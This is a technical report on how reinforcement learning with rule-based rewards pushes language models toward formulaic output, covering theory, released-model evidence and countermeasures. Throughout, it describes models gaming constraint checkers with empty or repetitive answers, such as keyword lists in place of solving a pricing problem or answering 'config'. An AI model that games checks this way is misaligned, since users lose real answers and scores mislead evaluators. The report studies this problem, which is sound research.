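# Training-time countermeasures against formulaic output under rule-based rewards

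## What rule-based rewards check and how output becomes formulaic

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. After it has learned to do this from a large body of text, its developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a scoring function gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The scorer is often a preference reward model, a network trained on people's choices between outputs to score the quality of new ones. Developers also use rule-based rewards, which need no learned scorer. A program counts words, looks for a keyword or matches a format, and the model receives the reward if the output passes the test. Many papers call these "verifiable rewards" and the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

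Rule-based rewards take little compute and raise the scores they target. But during training, a model's outputs may move toward a few formulaic forms that pass the check and that people judge worse than what the model wrote before. This report calls that movement templated drift. Researchers have tried four changes to training that might prevent it. The important measures for each are how much of the gain on the check it keeps and how much of the lost quality it restores.

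### What the program tests

Much of the evidence comes from instruction following, where requests include constraints on the form of the answer. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts that use 25 types of instruction a short program can verify. One prompt asks what happened while the Tang dynasty ruled China, and requires the answer to contain "war" at least 8 times and "peace" at least 10 times. A two-line program can check this by counting each word and returning 1 or 0 for whether it meets the minimum, without checking what the answer says about China.

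A checker score is the share of outputs, or of individual constraints, that pass. In late 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint on 76.89% of the IFEval prompts and met 83.57% of the individual constraints. Zhou and colleagues worried mainly that a literal test would fail good outputs, such as one with its required closing line in bold. They therefore added a looser check that strips asterisks or drops the first or last line, then tests again. The opposite error, passing an output that doesn't answer the prompt, becomes more serious when the same program supplies the reward, because training then reinforces whatever passes.

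Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, used such checkers for training and named the method IF-RLVR. They took requests from a public dataset, attached up to six constraints to each, and rewarded the model for the constraints it met. (They also built IFBench, a harder benchmark with 58 further constraints.) In its plain form the reward is the share of constraints met. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, write it as

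$$r(c, y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(c_i, y),$$

where $y$ is the output, $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are the constraints and $v_i$ is the checker for constraint $i$. The request itself, $x$, does not appear in the formula.

### How the reward changes the model

The usual training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics with a learned reward model to score outputs. IF-RLVR replaces the reward model with the checker.

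1. The model produces a group of outputs to the same prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64; Pyatkin and colleagues mostly used 16.
2. The checker scores each output.
3. From each score the algorithm subtracts the group's mean, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The quotient is the output's advantage.
4. Every token of an output receives that output's advantage. An update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to go far in a single step.
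5. A separate term in the training objective, the KL penalty, charges a cost for distance from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The coefficient β sets the size of the cost.

Suppose the model gives these four (invented) answers to the Tang prompt.

| Output | "war" | "peace" | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound essay, both counts too low | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1.51 |
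| B: sound essay, one count reached | 9 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| C: sound essay, both counts reached | 8 | 10 | 1 | +0.90 |
| D: "war" 8 times, then "peace" 10 times, nothing else | 8 | 10 | 1 | +0.90 |

The mean reward is 0.625, and the standard deviation is 0.415 if the sum of squared deviations is divided by four. Dividing by three, which is also common, gives advantages between −1.31 and +0.78. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on GRPO's loss function, lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate. Either way, C and D have the same advantage, so the update reinforces both the essay and the word list. B contains information about the Tang dynasty, but the update makes it less likely. If all four outputs had passed, every advantage would be zero and the reward would not influence which of them the model writes next time.

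Yoon and colleagues describe the gap with Bayes' rule. The best output for a request $x$ with constraints $c$ is the one that maximises

$$\log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x).$$

The rule-based reward stands in for the left-hand term, which measures whether the output meets the constraints. No part of the reward corresponds to the right-hand term, which measures how plausible the output is as a response to the request alone. In GRPO, only the KL penalty counters a loss of answer quality, and it is often weak or absent. Yoon and colleagues set its weight, β, to 0.001, and Pyatkin and colleagues set it to 0 when they started from base models, which have had no training in dialogue.

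If C and D were always reinforced equally, the model would probably go on writing mostly essays, as it did at the start. But they are reinforced equally only when both pass. An essay must work eighteen required words into running prose and will often miss one, whereas a bare list hardly ever does, so over many groups writing lists earns more reward than writing essays. The effect should grow as constraints get harder to reconcile with the task, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice. The results of Yoon and colleagues fit this account. Under IF-RLVR, constraints on individual words, which had been hardest for the models before training, brought the largest rise in checker score, the largest fall in quality as rated by a language model, and much shorter answers.

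Chance can narrow the range of outputs too. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) analyzes training on small samples, where random fluctuations add up across updates and shift probability onto some ways of reasoning while others fade. It studies reasoning mainly in mathematics and code, so applying the analysis to prose is an inference, though the mechanism does not depend on the subject matter.

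GRPO's treatment of length may also contribute to formulaic output. The original formula averages over the tokens of each output, so each token of an 18-token list counts twenty times as much as each token of a 360-token essay with the same positive advantage. Among failing outputs, the averaging penalises each token of a long output less, and *OR Else* cites later work in which GRPO's bias favoured longer responses. Whether outputs become shorter or longer probably depends on how many pass.

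### A pricing problem answered with keywords

Pyatkin and colleagues print an output from an over-optimised model. The prompt is a school exercise about a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each and sells 25 more for every 1-yuan cut in price. The task is to find the cut that maximises daily profit. The prompt also includes constraints unrelated to flowers: use "interview" at least five times, write at least 972 words, include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight at least six passages with asterisks.

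The exercise takes two lines of algebra. With a price cut of $x$ yuan, the daily profit is $(40-x)(20+25x)$, which peaks at 10,404 yuan when $x = 19.6$. The printed output just repeats the five required words, in asterisks and in the same order, with no algebra or numbers: call, implement, physical, shoulder, interview, interview. A few rounds satisfy the keyword and highlighting constraints, and enough rounds also satisfy the word count, so the output scores very well on the reward used to train the model.

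### Three forms of drift

The flower-shop output is an extreme case of repeating phrases within one response. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behaviour on a smaller scale, with a model writing "p p p" to meet a required count. Milder cases are harder to catch. The model in *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), trained to write very long texts, sometimes reached the required length by slightly rewording earlier passages, although the reward already penalised overlapping sentences and word sequences. Researchers can measure verbatim repetition directly. Yoon and colleagues computed the fraction of adjacent token pairs in a response that are distinct. For one small model, it fell from 0.713 before training to 0.177 after a run that had become repetitive.

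Other formulaic answers are minimal rather than long. Guo and colleagues describe a request for a blog post title in double angle brackets, which a model can pass by returning the placeholder "<<title>>". In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a user wants a list defining preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The IF-RLVR model returned only the four words with the right markers. Another user wants a Python function explained without using any word more than five times. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave a sound three-sentence explanation that passed. Afterwards it answered only "config", which also passed, but the score from a language model judge fell from 7 to 1 out of 10. Because the earlier explanation already passed, there was no reward to gain on this prompt, so the habit had presumably spread from prompts with harder constraints.

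A model may also reuse a stock frame, such as an opening, a layout or a line of argument, whatever the user asks. Each output may read well on its own. LongWriter-Zero began using formulaic openings such as "Early morning..." because a learned reward model for writing reliably scored them highly. Adding a learned scorer, which is one of the four countermeasures, can therefore also lead to templates.

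Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, show why ordinary monitoring can miss a shared frame. They trained agents, models that act over several turns, and studied the reasoning each model wrote before acting. Developers commonly track entropy, a measure of how much the text varies when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. The total variety of the reasoning $Z$ over all prompts $X$ splits into two parts,

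$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X),$$

and the entropy that developers track is only $H(Z \mid X)$, the variety within a prompt. The other part, $I(X;Z)$, expresses how far the reasoning depends on the prompt. It can fall to zero while the tracked entropy stays high, a state that Wang and colleagues call template collapse. Their test takes a piece of reasoning and asks which of the prompts in a batch makes it most probable. With 64 prompts and wholly generic reasoning, the right prompt comes out on top 1.56% of the time, which is chance. One of their measures of dependence on the prompt correlated with final task performance at +0.39, while the entropy measures correlated at between −0.11 and −0.14. These are reasoning traces, and nobody should assume the same figures for finished answers.

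Measurements of this kind are rare. Many studies report only that average quality fell after training, which does not show whether the answers became repetitive, empty or all alike. A rater who scores one output at a time cannot notice that several hundred others begin the same way.

### Four countermeasures and two yardsticks

Raising β increases the KL penalty for departing from the way the model wrote before reinforcement learning. A preference reward adds a learned estimate of quality to the rule-based score, and is often gated, meaning that only outputs that pass the check can receive it. A diversity bonus adds reward for an output that differs from other outputs to the same prompt or from earlier outputs. A repetition penalty deducts reward for reused word sequences during training. It is different from the setting of the same name, which discourages repeats when a finished model generates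 text.

These countermeasures do not all address the same form of drift. A repetition penalty would not affect "Config", which contains no repeated phrase, and a diversity bonus could reward four empty answers if each were worded differently.

Two ratios let us compare the methods. In an invented study, a model starts with a checker score of 30% and a quality rating of 6.0. Training on the rule-based reward alone changes these to 50% and 4.0, while training with a countermeasure changes them to 45% and 5.0.

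$$\text{checker gain kept} = \frac{45-30}{50-30} = 0.75 \qquad \text{quality loss recovered} = \frac{5.0-4.0}{6.0-4.0} = 0.5$$

The countermeasure keeps three quarters of the gain and restores half of the loss. Both figures are needed because the starting model, with no further training, would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The ratios compare methods fairly within one study, where the starting model, constraints and raters are the same. They are only roughly comparable across studies because the denominators depend on how long the rule-based run lasted and how much damage it did. When the loss was small, a trivial change in rating can produce a large fraction.

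The source of the quality rating matters just as much. Quality is human-judged when people read or heard the outputs and rated them or chose between them, and LLM-judged when another language model scored them using a prompt. Yoon and colleagues mostly asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a single whole number from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity together, and Pyatkin and colleagues used GPT-4.1. Zhou and colleagues called human evaluation expensive, slow and hard to reproduce, but warned in the same passage that a model's evaluations may be biased or limited by the evaluator's own ability. Most of the published figures are LLM-judged. If a language model had supplied the ratings in the invented study, a recovery of 0.5 would mean that half of the drop in that model's ratings had been reversed, and only a separate test with readers could establish whether they noticed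 any improvement.

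## What released models show

Most of the outputs described so far came from research runs, but released models show a similar pattern. Because hardly anyone can repeat a developer's training with one setting changed, released models are better evidence that quality falls than of what causes or prevents the fall.

### Frontier models on IFBench

Yoon and colleagues gave frontier models the prompts from IFBench and found that models with higher checker scores tended to have lower quality scores. The checker score was the share of prompts for which the response met every instruction, using the looser version of the tests. The quality score was the average of ratings from 1 to 10 by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

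The models that pass the most checks can answer requests well, but they answer them less well when the prompt adds constraints to check. Yoon and colleagues gave models the same requests with and without the constraints. Without them, every model in this comparison received high ratings. With them, ratings were lower, and they fell most for the models with the highest checker scores.

In the most extreme example, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a request with an explanation that the three judges rated 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker passed this response, and the judges rated it 2.00. This single prompt was picked to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such answers occur. The constraint did not force a bad answer, since an ordinary explanation can easily contain five numbers.

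Some constraints force any writer to compromise on quality. A person, for example, would write a worse tiramisu recipe if no word could occur twice. Part of the fall in quality therefore comes from the difficulty of the task, and the comparison doesn't estimate how good the best passing answer could be. Difficulty could even explain why models with higher checker scores write worse answers. Suppose two models write equally well, but only one follows awkward constraints when they make its answers stilted. That model would have the higher checker score and the lower quality even if it had never been trained on a checker.

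The ratings have a weakness of their own. The prompt for the judges asks, among other things, how well the response conforms to the constraints, but Yoon and colleagues describe the result as a rating of the response as an answer to the request. If a judge sees only the request, it may mark down a required oddity, such as an emoji after every sentence, as a fault. Averaging three judges reduces the effect of any one model's bias, but not of biases that all three share. (How closely such judges agree with people is a question for the studies with human raters.)

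Developers and evaluators often treat the checker score as a measure of instruction following in general. According to Yoon and colleagues, the widely used evaluation platform Artificial Analysis measures instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone. On a page for software developers, NVIDIA lists an IFBench score of 82% for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model under "Instruction Following", against 74% to 78% for three competitors. Yet Yoon and colleagues say that models trained by reinforcement learning for instruction following, such as Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4, tend to combine high checker scores with low quality.

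### Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning

Comparing a model with its own earlier version removes some of these doubts. The Allen Institute for AI released the checkpoint (the saved model) from each stage of training Olmo 3, a family of open models. The models first learned to imitate example answers, then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The last stage was reinforcement learning with a mixture of rule-based and judge rewards.

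Yoon and colleagues compared three of the reinforcement-learned checkpoints with their DPO predecessors on IFBench. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint passed more checks but received lower quality ratings. Its responses were also less probable under the DPO model when that model was given the request without the added requirements. This fits the argument that the rule-based reward omits how plausible a response is as an answer. The support is weak, though, because even an excellent answer in an unusual required format would be improbable under a model that was not given the requirement.

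*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also reports the developers' own evaluations of this stage, with scores on IFBench and AlpacaEval. In AlpacaEval, a language model judge compares two models' answers to general requests, and the score is a win rate adjusted for answer length. "Think" models write out their reasoning before they answer, while "Instruct" models answer directly.

| Model | IFBench: DPO | IFBench: after RL | AlpacaEval: DPO | AlpacaEval: after RL |
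|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 28.3 | 41.6 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Think 32B, version 3.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| Think 32B, version 3.1 | 34.4 | 68.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| Instruct 7B | 29.3 | 32.3 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Instruct 32B | 36.3 | 39.7 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

The checker score rose in every row, and the AlpacaEval score fell in every row except the first. AlpacaEval scores varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the small changes in the 7B models deserve little weight. The 32B models' scores fell by much more than that. Ettinger and colleagues note that language model judges tend to prefer long answers, but this is unlikely to explain the falls because AlpacaEval's adjustment is meant to remove the effect of that preference.

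The two Think 32B rows make the cleanest comparison. Version 3.1 continues the run that produced version 3.0, from 750 training steps to 2,300 on the same dataset. The extra steps raised the IFBench score by 20.5 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 5.1 points to 69.1, the same score the model had before DPO.

Across models, however, the size of the loss does not correspond to the size of the gain in checker score. Instruct 32B gained only 3.4 points on IFBench but lost 9.9 on AlpacaEval. During the same stage, its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 35.2 to 67.8. Of the 171,950 prompts in the Instruct training set, 38,000 had constraints, and the rest covered mathematics, code and general chat. Training on any of these kinds of prompts might have changed how the model writes, and comparing finished checkpoints cannot separate their effects.

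Ettinger and colleagues took a 7B Think model from before DPO and trained it only on IFEval-style constraints. Its IFEval score rose while its AlpacaEval score fell. Training on the full mixture of tasks achieved a similar IFEval score and kept AlpacaEval high. They credit the language model judge, which rewarded good answers to the mixture's chat prompts. That may be right, but the mixture also added mathematics and code and reduced the share of constraint prompts, so the judge is only one of several possible causes.

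In Olmo 3's training, the judge scored only chat prompts. On prompts with constraints, the reward was 1 if the response passed every check and 0 otherwise, regardless of quality. A model trained this way could learn to chat well and still answer constrained requests with a bare list of words. AlpacaEval scores probably wouldn't show this, since most of its requests are ordinary, but quality ratings on IFBench would. The two sets of measurements are therefore compatible even where AlpacaEval scores held steady.

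### The KL penalty in developers' recipes

Technical reports describe which countermeasures developers use, and sometimes why. Practice on the KL penalty has changed within two years. *Tulu 3* (2024), an early open recipe for training on verifiable rewards, kept the penalty. Its developers found that lowering the penalty's coefficient, β, let the model move further from its starting point, and that more movement usually meant a lower average score across benchmarks. In one comparison, however, the model that had moved furthest had the highest average.

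DeepSeek also kept the penalty in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with β at 0.001, but every 400 steps it replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. R1-Zero, the first of the two models in that report, trained for 10,400 steps, so its reference model changed about 25 times. When the reference model is updated like this, the penalty limits how fast the trained model can drift but not how far it ends up from the original.

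By the end of 2025, Ettinger and colleagues had dropped the KL penalty altogether. They note that several other teams had already done so, that the model can change more freely without it, and that removing it did not lead to over-optimisation or unstable training. The claim about over-optimisation is hard to reconcile with the AlpacaEval scores of their 32B models, although those scores cannot show that a KL penalty would have helped. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five runs on an NVIDIA model without a KL term, though these were experiments and not the recipe for a release.

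KL divergence, the quantity behind the penalty, has meanwhile found a different use. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with GRPO, using settings close to those in its earlier papers. It then trained a single student model to match more than ten of these specialists by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right),$$

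where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight given to that specialist. The formula looks like a KL penalty, but it pulls the student toward models that have already been through reinforcement learning. If a specialist had learned to answer a request for an explanation with five numbers, this objective would teach the student to do the same. NVIDIA merged more than ten specialists in a similar way for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Readers should therefore not take the word "KL" in a recent recipe as a sign that the developer anchored the model to its earlier way of writing.

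### Learned measures of quality

Developers have been wary of combining a learned quality score with a rule-based one. *Tulu 3* tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward but got better results without them, apparently because the scores added noise. It used the reward model only to initialize the value function, a network that predicts the reward during training. DeepSeek also avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*, because it had seen models learn to exploit these reward models in large runs.

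R1 received preference rewards on general requests only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek found that using these rewards for longer could lead the model to exploit the reward model. DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness on preferences from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than from people. V3 chose between pairs of answers, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs on which its preference was clear.

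Later recipes use generative reward models, language models that write out an assessment of an answer. NVIDIA chose one for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), citing research in which such models generalised better than traditional reward models and so reduced the risk of exploitation. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the model in training itself judges answers against written rubrics on tasks that a program cannot easily check, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. DeepSeek reports that this makes scoring robust with few human annotations. But a model that helps to grade its own output may fail to penalise the habits it has acquired.

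These developers mostly apply the learned score and the rule-based check to different prompts or at different stages. Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-R1 divide them by type of prompt. NVIDIA's training guide *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists one specialist for instruction following and another for chat, trained on human feedback. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gives instruction following its own stage with verifiable rewards, partly using training data from Pyatkin and colleagues. An earlier preference stage had raised the IFBench score by 0.7 points in one 8B model and 3.3 in another, so preference training did not reduce compliance there. But a quality score that is never applied to constrained outputs can keep them from becoming formulaic only through habits that carry over from other prompts.

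### Rewards for language and length

Some developers also reward or penalise the form of the text. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on whether its answers were correct and in the required format. The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. This slightly reduced task performance, which DeepSeek accepted because people prefer text they can read. Few developers have openly made this trade-off.

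Other reward terms control length. DeepSeek used different length penalties to train the faster and slower reasoning modes of V4. In the run on constraints in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, a response that scored no better than its group's average began to lose reward once it passed 32,768 tokens, up to a maximum of 0.25. This penalty discourages long failures but would not affect a model that answered "config". Neither the length terms nor the language term penalizes repeated phrases.

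The Olmo 3 developers also read outputs when they selected the final Instruct checkpoints. After considering average benchmark scores and answer length, they did what they call a "vibe test", looking for bad behaviour that the benchmarks might miss. Reading outputs can reveal a shared opening, but it only helps developers choose among the checkpoints that training has produced. The 32B Instruct model they selected still scored 9.9 points lower on AlpacaEval than its DPO predecessor.

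## What theory predicts for each countermeasure

Comparing released models cannot separate the causes of the quality loss, but mathematical analysis can isolate one change at a time. For a given reward and KL penalty, an exact formula gives the best possible policy, meaning the best probability distribution over outputs. Training would reach this policy under ideal conditions, but real runs usually end at a different one.

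### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the reference model's probability of writing output $y$, and let $r(y)$ be the reward. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

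The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on outputs that the reference model rarely produces. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the optimum as

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To prove it, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Put this into $J$ and the reference model cancels out:

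$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the exponential factor as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. This lets them distinguish two ways training can go wrong. The reward and penalty may define a target that people don't want, or training may fail to reach a good target. Without the penalty, the target is bad even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, however few there are.

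### What a pass/fail reward leaves unchanged

Suppose the reward is 1 for an output that passes the check and 0 for one that fails. The formula then multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same number, $e^{1/\beta}/Z$. If one passing answer was three times as likely as another under the reference model, it is still three times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of β. (When the reward is the share of constraints met, the same holds among outputs that meet the same number.)

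Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out this pass/fail case in full. If the reference model passes with probability $A$, the pass rate at the optimum is

$$\mu = \frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - A + A\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

Two hypothetical reference models each pass 20% of the time. Substantive answers account for 15 of those percentage points in the strong starter but only 4 in the weak starter, and templated answers account for the rest. With β = 0.5, the odds of passing rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and both models reach a pass rate of about 65%.

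| | Substantive passes | Templated passes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong starter, before training | 15.0% | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| Strong starter, at the optimum | 48.7% | 16.2% | 35.1% |
| Weak starter, before training | 4.0% | 16.0% | 80.0% |
| Weak starter, at the optimum | 13.0% | 51.9% | 35.1% |

At any β, three quarters of the strong starter's passes are still substantive, and four fifths of the weak starter's are still templated. Lowering β raises the pass rate, and as β approaches zero, the result approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the reference model with its failing outputs discarded.

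Average quality can fall even at this optimum. Suppose the failures are mostly sound essays that miss a word count, and that sound answers have a quality of 0.8 whether or not they pass, while templates have a quality of 0.3. The strong starter's average then falls from 0.78 to 0.72, and the weak starter's falls from 0.72 to 0.54 because most of the probability taken from its failing essays goes to passing templates. A KL penalty can therefore preserve the quality of the reference model's passing answers, but it cannot improve it. A higher β would protect the weak starter's average, but it would also reduce the checker gain.

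Without a penalty, the filtered model and a model that always writes the same list of words score equally under the objective, because both earn the maximum reward of 1. A run without a penalty, like Olmo 3's, may still end near its starting point because each update is small, but if it drifted away, nothing in the objective would bring it back.

### How far a model must move

The formula also gives the smallest divergence that can produce a given pass rate. In Dymetman's notation, moving from $A$ to $\mu$ costs at least

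$$\kappa(\mu) = \mu\log\frac{\mu}{A} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-A}.$$

If the pass rate rises from 22.2% to 41.4%, the two terms are 0.258 and −0.166, so the minimum is about 0.09 nats (this illustrative calculation is not from any of the papers). A model that moved only this far would keep the reference model's mix of answers within both the passing and failing groups. Its average quality would change only because more answers passed. If passing answers rated two points lower than failing ones on a ten-point scale, the average would fall by 0.19 × 2, or about 0.4 points.

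Actual losses in quality are much larger. Across the five model settings that Yoon and colleagues trained on the rule-based reward, the average checker score on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while LLM-judged quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a scale from 1 to 10. If the shift from failing to passing answers explained the whole fall, passing answers would have to rate about 8.6 points below failing ones, when the largest possible gap is 9. That is implausible, so the checker gain did not require a loss this large, and the models' passing or failing answers must themselves have become worse.

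Producing the illustrative gain would require a β of about 1.1, over a thousand times the 0.001 that Yoon and colleagues used. At 0.001, the optimal policy passes practically every time on any prompt where the reference model has a noticeable pass rate. GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which is at most about one half for pass/fail rewards.

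The same β also leads to different pass rates on different prompts. Dymetman calculates that a 90% pass rate requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it passes 50% of the time. He suggests that developers choose a target pass rate and derive β from that target and an estimate of the reference model's pass rate. Published experiments instead try several values of β and measure the results.

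### Why trained models still drift

If the filtered model is the optimum for a tiny β and keeps the reference model's mix of passing answers, training with a tiny β should preserve that mix. In practice, models trained this way write "config", partly because real training differs from the formula in several ways.

When β, the weight on the divergence penalty, is tiny, the model can move far from the reference model with little penalty. A change improves the objective if the rise in pass rate exceeds β times the added divergence. At β = 0.001, a rise of one percentage point offsets 10 nats. If the reference model answers a prompt with just "config" once in 10,000 attempts, a model that always gave this answer would be 9.2 nats away. Its penalty would be 0.0092, so it would score higher than any model that passed one percentage point less often, however close that model stayed to the reference.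 At β = 0.5 the penalty would be 4.6, which is more than the maximum reward from the check.

The filtered model would still score higher than the model that always answers "config", but Dymetman argues that training may be unable to reach it. To imitate the filtered model, a network must assign the right probabilities at every point where a passing answer could branch, and track what the check still requires. Always writing one passing answer is far easier because the network only has to memorise one sequence of tokens. Researchers suspect that no ordinary language model exactly matches the filtered model, even when the check requires only a single word.

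Dymetman demonstrates the effect with a model small enough to compute exactly. It writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and an output passes if the first and last tokens match. The starting model passes about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot adjust the last token to match the first. At β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on the three outputs that repeat one token throughout, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on one of them. The filtered model would give about half of its probability to the other six passing outputs, which the trained model rarely produces.

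Dymetman concludes that the objective is at fault, since the same small model can come much closer to the filtered one. This evidence is less favourable than it sounds, because the version that comes closest by one of his two measures passes only 39% of the time, so it keeps its variety by giving up nearly all of the checker gain. A further test supports him better. When the trained model can see both earlier tokens, and so could match the filtered model exactly, direct training at a small β still collapses because the steep early gains in pass rate carry it toward a single output. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduces the collapse. It is unknown whether the same would hold for a language model writing paragraphs, and Dymetman presents his argument as a qualitative prediction rather than a theorem.

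Small samples also cause the chance narrowing described earlier, even where the objective is neutral. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) simulates this in GRPO with three correct tokens. A token that by chance comes up more often in one batch gets a larger total update and comes up more often in the next. Even when the three tokens started equally likely, one came to dominate, while the overall rate of correct answers stayed high. A correct answer that becomes too rare to appear in the samples cannot recover, because GRPO reinforces only what it samples.

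*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) derives an equation for this drift that resembles a standard model in population genetics, in which gene variants with no advantage die out by chance. The random term is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves it. Chance favours no particular kind of answer, so it explains why a model settles on a few forms but not why it prefers templates. That preference most likely arises because a template passes more reliably than an essay.

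The narrowing is large in trained models, at least on tasks with checkable solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counts the different correct solutions a model finds in eight attempts, beyond the first. After training with GRPO or a close variant, the average count fell by 98% to 99% in a model with half a billion parameters and by 42% to 72% in larger ones. The count could fall even when the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose.

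Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one prompt can change its answers to others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a trained model gave fewer different answers than the base model even on questions it had not yet solved. Those questions contribute no update, so the loss of variety had spread from the questions it had solved. This makes it more plausible that the "config" habit spread from prompts with harder constraints.

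### Adding a quality score

To improve the mix of passing answers, the reward has to differ between them. The simplest way is to add a quality score $q(y)$ with weight $w$:

$$r(y) = v(y) + w\,q(y),$$

where $v(y)$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Among passing answers, the optimum now multiplies the odds of a better answer over a worse one by $e^{w\Delta q/\beta}$, where $\Delta q$ is the difference in quality.

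For the weak starter, the odds of a substantive pass against a templated one begin at 4 to 16. Suppose the scorer correctly rates them 0.8 and 0.3, with $w = 1$ and β = 0.25. The odds are then multiplied by $e^{0.5/0.25} = e^2$, which raises the substantive share of passes from 20% to about 65%. This equals the earlier pass rate only because both calculations multiply odds of 1 to 4 by $e^2$. With β = 0.5, the share would reach 40%. The share depends on $w$ and β only through their ratio, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

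A plain sum has a side effect, because it also pays for quality in failing outputs. A failing output earns more than a passing one whenever

$$w\,(q_{\text{fail}} - q_{\text{pass}}) > 1.$$

With $w = 3$, a failing essay rated 0.8 earns 2.4, more than the 1.9 a passing template rated 0.3 earns. If scores stay between 0 and 1, a failing essay can't outscore a passing one when the weight is 1 or less. Many preference reward models produce unbounded scores, so no fixed weight is safe for them without rescaling.

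A gated reward removes the problem by paying the bonus only to outputs that pass:

$$r(y) = v(y)\,\bigl(1 + w\,q(y)\bigr).$$

A failing essay now earns 0 and a passing essay earns at least 1, as long as the quality score is never negative. The choice of reward matters even at $w = 1$, where no failing essay can earn more than a passing one. The table gives the weak starter's optimum for β = 0.25, again with failing essays rated 0.8.

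| Reward | Pass rate | Substantive share of passes | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 0.72 |
| Rule-based reward alone | 93% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Plain sum | 81% | 65% | 0.66 |
| Gated | 99% | 65% | 0.63 |

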